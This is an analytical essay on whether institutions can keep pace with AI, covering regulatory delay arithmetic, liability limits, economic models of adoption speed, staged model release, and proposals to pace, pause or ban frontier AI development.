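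Consent also requires people to know what they are consenting to. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues in a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that US agencies already use AI to write regulations but don't disclose which ones. Anyone who wants to go to court over an agency's improper use of AI must first find out that it happened. Disclosure would add almost no delay. In Cambridge, planners let people opt out of having their responses summarized by AI. About 5% did, and staff read those responses themselves.

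AI could make agreement easier by translating, finding compromises, showing each side what it would give up under a proposal, or even negotiating for both sides. But a union or a government would still have to decide whether to accept the result, and its members may want time to argue about it. Skipping that debate can produce a deal sooner, but the deal can then collapse quickly, as OSHA found with its ergonomics rule.

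People can, however, give their consent before an emergency. Stock exchanges had agreed on their circuit breakers without time pressure, and in March 2020 the breakers halted the whole US market four times without anyone having to debate whether to stop trading. This works best when people can define the trigger in advance and easily undo the action. A fall in share prices is simple to measure, and trading resumes after a few minutes. Legislators would find it much harder to define a trigger for an AI system whose dangerous abilities nobody has yet identified.

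## Must institutions match the speed of technology, and what would narrow the gap?

Governments could shorten many of their delays, but they will still respond late to most new technology. The harm from a late response depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime and whether the response has to change with it.

### What happens during a fixed delay

Suppose a capability doubles every d months and an institution's response time is L months. By the time the response takes effect, the capability has grown by a factor of

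2^(L/d)

The FDA's most important rules took a median of 7.3 years, or 88 months. In that time, a capability that doubles every 24 months, as the number of transistors on a chip did, grows about 13-fold. A capability that doubles every seven months, which is slightly slower than METR's long-run figure for AI agents' time horizons, grows about 6,000-fold. The last column uses the agents' faster pace since 2023.

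| Response time | Growth if doubling takes 24 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 44 months | 3.6-fold | 78-fold | 1,400-fold |
| 88 months | 13-fold | 6,000-fold | 2-million-fold |

Halving an agency's response time reduces the growth factor to its square root, so responding faster helps a great deal even if the agency never catches up. But if the doubling time falls from 24 months to seven, the agency would have to respond in 26 months instead of 88 to keep growth during that time at 13-fold. If neither the doubling time nor the response time changes, each new rule is as out of date as the last, and the gap doesn't widen.

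These factors matter most for rules that name a level of capability or computing power, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations, but they are a poor guide to harm. The number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the harm chips cause did not grow in proportion. Harm can level off as technology improves. For example, once software can imitate a voice well enough to fool a bank, further improvement adds little to that kind of fraud.

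Harm can also jump when a model becomes able to do something dangerous that earlier models couldn't, and institutions then need to respond before the jump. If the dangerous level of capability is eight times today's, it is three doublings away. Three doublings take six years if each takes 24 months, but only 21 months if each takes seven. A response that takes four years would be in time at the slower pace but more than two years late at the faster one.

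### Reacting harder to old information

An institution that can't act sooner may be tempted to act more forcefully. Engineers use a simple equation to study corrections that depend on out-of-date information:

x'(t) = −k x(t − T)

Here x is the error in policy, positive when rules are too lax and negative when they are too strict. T is the age of the information officials act on, and k is how much they correct policy per year, as a multiple of the error they see. The error dies away only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, policy swings between too lax and too strict by growing amounts. Something similar happens in a shower with a long pipe, when someone keeps turning up the heat until the water feels warm, gets scalded, and then turns it down too far.

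The table shows what happens when information is one year old and the error starts at 1.

| Strength of correction (k) | Successive peaks in the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1, with no overshoot | The error shrinks steadily |
| 1 | 1, then −0.5, then +0.24 | The swings die away |
| 2 | 1, then −1.5, then +2.1 | The swings grow |

With four-year-old information, k has to stay below 0.39, so a correction that was merely clumsy with fresh information becomes destabilising.

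Nobody has measured k or T for a real regulator, and the equation leaves out officials' ability to forecast and to allow for rules that are already on the way. Laws are also hard to repeal, so an overshoot towards strictness may persist where the equation predicts a swing back. Still, the model gives a reason to shorten delays before strengthening responses. The June 2026 export controls were drastic, but officials reversed them within three weeks, so a mistake had little time to build up.

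### The case for general law

Both calculations assume that rules must follow the technology. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, rejects that assumption in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson argues that general law on fraud, negligence, contracts and defective products already covers most of the harm that new technology causes, so legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

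Defamation law can cover false statements by chatbots because it has never required a person to have written the offending words. ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. A company can be liable for such a statement if its careless design produced it, or if it keeps publishing the statement after learning that it is false. In 1983 a Georgia court took much the same approach to a phone book that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A rule like this doesn't need updating when a new model comes out, although each lawsuit still takes time.

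Dickinson also argues that hasty, technology-specific law does harm. Early lift laws regulated operators in odd detail. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

The main modern example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986, by one count only three years after the internet began. Congress wanted to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive systems. In 1996 it extended the act to nearly any computer connected to the internet. As computers spread, the ban on exceeding "authorized access" could plausibly be read to cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021.

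The act is good evidence that a law passed quickly can be a bad one, but it gives less support to Dickinson's remedy. Dickinson recommends broad wording, and the act did harm because its broad, vague wording came to cover more as the technology spread. Dickinson also wants courts to do most of the adapting, but they took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to settle what the words meant.

Dickinson prefers standards such as reasonable care to precise rules, because legislators don't have to foresee every case. But even when general wording works, it makes it harder for people to know what the law requires. In 1995 Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, but in 1998 the state's supreme court held that this standard was too vague.

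The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact outperforms restrictions in advance in many scenarios, which gives some theoretical support to the case for general law. But liability also has side effects. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes internet regulation, argues that waiting to regulate can be sensible. It compares regulation to an investment that a firm can't fully undo. When the benefits are uncertain and the decision can wait, keeping the option open has value. The post also argues that technology can't change faster than society, because people adopt it only as fast as they can adapt. That describes the slow spread of AI at work fairly well, but not a cyberattack, whose victims haven't adopted anything.

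### Harms that liability can't cover

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a firm worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can lose no more than $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $200 million on prevention, a fiftieth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance narrows this gap, but only up to the amount an insurer will cover.

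Courts also can't help unless the victim has someone to sue. If an anonymous attacker uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital, the hospital may never identify the attacker and would struggle to prove that the model's developer was at fault. Dickinson acknowledges a milder version of this problem with self-driving cars. When a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, an injured person may be unable to show which design decision caused it. Dickinson suggests that courts could then hold the maker liable without proof of fault. That is reasonable for a car crash that an insurer can pay for, but it doesn't help when the harm kills the potential plaintiffs or can't be undone.

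General law can also fail to remedy harms that money *can* compensate. In Ogburn's example of industrial accidents, the common law of negligence already applied, but most injured workers received no compensation until states passed new statutes.

General law is therefore a strong default when the harm is familiar, the injured party can identify who caused it, and whoever caused it can pay. It is a weak default when the harm is irreversible or very large, because following Dickinson's advice to impose restrictions after the harm would mean accepting the first disaster.

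### When is slower adoption worth it?

If some harms can't be undone, a society might gain by adopting a technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model to find out when. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In words, a sector should adopt when

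this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss from a disaster it can't escape

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 20%, 5% and 50%, which makes the starting risk of a trapped sector 0.5% a year. After 40 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 3%.

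They assume that a disaster does yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The best path of adoption then starts slowly and speeds up. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60. A better technology should thus spread more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its productivity, while a short delay loses little compared with a very large future benefit.

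That result depends heavily on how much people discount the future. Acemoglu and Lensman use a rate of 4% a year, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8%, so damage in the distant future counts for nearly as much as damage today. At 6%, their formula gives a shorter wait of about 31 years for the slower-growing technology and 24 for the faster-growing one, so the faster-growing technology should reach full adoption sooner, the reverse of their headline finding. They also find that faster growth favours faster adoption when possible damages are small relative to the benefits. The more robust conclusion is that adoption should be gradual and that the most dangerous uses should come last. They show that banning only those uses until the technology has proved fairly safe can be better than leaving firms alone.

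The model also assumes that people learn about dangers by waiting. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) shows that the conclusion can change if they learn from use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger when people can reverse it. Both kinds of learning occur. Wide use quickly reveals rare but immediate harms, but delayed harms take time to appear.

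Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two. In their model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator about its technology, and gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Under their assumptions, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so limiting it now preserves the option of stopping later. The blog's argument about options therefore applies to releasing a technology as well as to regulating it, and waiting to regulate can mean losing the more valuable option.

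*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) arrives at a related policy. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a limited trial, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. Taxes alone fail in the paper's model because the regulator can't observe what developers privately expect.

None of these models gives a number that a government could adopt as is, because nobody knows the probability of a disaster or how quickly evidence would reveal it. Delay also does harm that the people affected may never notice. A patient whose treatment arrives two years late usually doesn't know that it could have come sooner.

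### Remedies and the delays they shorten

Most proposals for narrowing the gap shorten one part of the response and leave the rest as it was.

| Remedy | What it shortens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Time to notice a problem | Officials must first define what to report |
| Soft law | Time to decide | Weak where compliance costs money |
| Preset triggers | Time to decide | Someone must foresee the danger, and firms can stay just below the line |
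| Sunset clauses | Time to correct a bad rule | Legislators often renew without much review |
| Standing emergency powers | Time to decide and to put into effect | Courts may block them, and officials may misuse them |
| Staged release | Nothing, but it delays the technology's spread | Rivals catch up |

Reporting requirements address the lag that Liu calls observational, but they also take time to write. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, officials had not decided which incidents must be reported, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

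Soft law means guidelines, codes and private standards that courts can't directly enforce. Marchant favors it mainly because it avoids the legislature altogether. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls people insisting 15 years earlier on waiting for a US law specific to nanotechnology, which still didn't exist in 2021.

Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme did what it promised, and having a mechanism doesn't prove that it works. The programmes that worked best had indirect enforcement and seemed legitimate to the people they covered. Leading journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists follow agreed standards. Marchant acknowledges that it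 is harder to get AI companies to follow a guideline that would reduce their profits. Soft law has been most useful in AI as a first draft of legislation, since California's 2025 law largely made companies' existing safety frameworks compulsory.

Institutions can decide before an emergency what will trigger a response, as stock exchanges do with trading halts. Liu proposes such triggers for warehouse robots. A review would begin if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%, or if one platform controlled over half of a region's automated capacity. Responses could include faster competition reviews and retraining that firms help pay for. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations and hasn't tested them.

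They also show how a firm could avoid a trigger. An operator that raised robot hours by 19% a year would more than double them in five years without starting a review under the first test. Liu suggests auditing the data and regularly revising the thresholds. A limit on cumulative growth would close this particular gap. A trigger also can't start a review based on something nobody measures, so it depends on the reporting duties.

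A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. This makes it less risky to act on thin evidence, though it doesn't make the first response faster. Most of Britain's emergency Covid-19 act lapsed after two years. A sunset clause would have forced Congress to reconsider the Delaney Clause on food additives long before 1996. Legislators may renew laws out of habit, however. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act that it had set to expire.

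Emergency powers are the fastest remedy and the easiest to misuse, and courts may block their use, as they did with several of OSHA's emergency standards. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends holding off on heavy regulation now while building the government's capacity to regulate well later. This avoids locking in bad early rules. But an unused power doesn't reduce harm, and a government could keep preparing until the technology was too entrenched to change, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

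An institution's powers are useful only to the extent that it has the capacity to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models before release. Under the proposal, the centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could launch if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to finish the tests in time.

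### How much time staged release gains

A developer can also slow the technology's spread by releasing a new model to a few users first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, which gave them 63 days to find and fix flaws in their software before a model of the same class went on general sale.

Rivals limit what this can achieve. Once a comparable model is open-weight, meaning that the files that make it run can be downloaded, anyone can use it without the developer's safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer gap for hacking ability. Counted from April, these gaps suggest that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos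 Preview would arrive between early July and early November. It could come later if Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead, since both gaps are averages.

| Task | Time needed | Fits in three to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's minimum for one evaluation | 1–2 weeks | Yes |
| Designing the US testing framework | About 2 months | Yes |
| Passing California's frontier AI law, from introduction to signature | About 9 months | No |
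| Writing an OSHA standard | 52–138 months | No |

Three to seven months is valuable to a hospital that uses the time to repair its network, but much less valuable to a legislature. At the recent pace, AI agents' time horizons would grow 1.6- to 3-fold in the same period. The gain also depends on the selected organisations, because finding a flaw early doesn't make anyone safer unless they repair it before November.

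The gap isn't completely fixed, because the followers partly depend on the leaders. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese companies train on the output of American models and may steal their methods, so slowing the leaders would also slow the followers somewhat. Restricting access to a model could have a similar effect if it gave competitors less output to copy.

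### Proposals to pace, pause or ban

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but aren't asking for a slowdown now.

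Companies that want to slow down can ask for a law because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped write the letter. These companies would also benefit from rules that held back competitors, so their support is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems.

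The AI Futures Project followed in August with four ways for the United States to pace development:

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies spend all their computing power on serving customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
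| Older models for research | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Auditors must recognise what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | For example, 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk is a judgement, and companies will lobby the assessors |

The group prefers the risk cap in principle, because it rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down, but considers it the hardest to run well. It admits that 1% is "enormously high". With three companies at the limit, the chance of a catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group accepts that figure because, in its worked example, it estimates the risk of an unrestrained race at 75%.

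Whether pacing would help depends on what researchers do with the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan turns the group's judgements into a model. In the model, a company must keep monthly risk under a ceiling close to the group's 1%. It must also reach every milestone no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake it. At full speed, the company would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, so it has at most 30 months.

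In this scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, for a total of about 17 months. The company can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If it were half as productive, the safety work would take 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

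Gan finds that a company can do reasonably well by working on safety first and then repeating its normal development path. In the model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a path that would have taken half of a company's computing power takes only an eighth if the company starts a year late. In the hardest case where one version of this plan still works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

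The most serious objection is that other countries may not join. A critic in the debate thread *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that governments would either pause with too small a coalition or give up. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. A country halting alone could thus gain about a year, less than the 16 months by which the EU postponed its first high-risk rules. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules could push development to places with less oversight and delay useful applications.

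Some people who worry about AI also consider a full stop too blunt. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues for slowing progress rather than halting it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that forcing companies to slow down would have seemed premature, and the tools for doing it poor, until a recent hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz supports preparing tools for a slowdown, and favoured moving resources into safety work even without one.

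Proposals for a ban go further. A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. A narrower definition would avoid that, but legislators would have to say in advance which abilities make an unbuilt system too dangerous, which is also what makes triggers hard to write.

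A pause, a cap and a ban all require a way to check that rivals comply. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Inspectors, monitoring equipment and agreed procedures take time to put in place, so a government that waits until it wants a pause could spend much of the year it hopes to gain learning how to enforce it.
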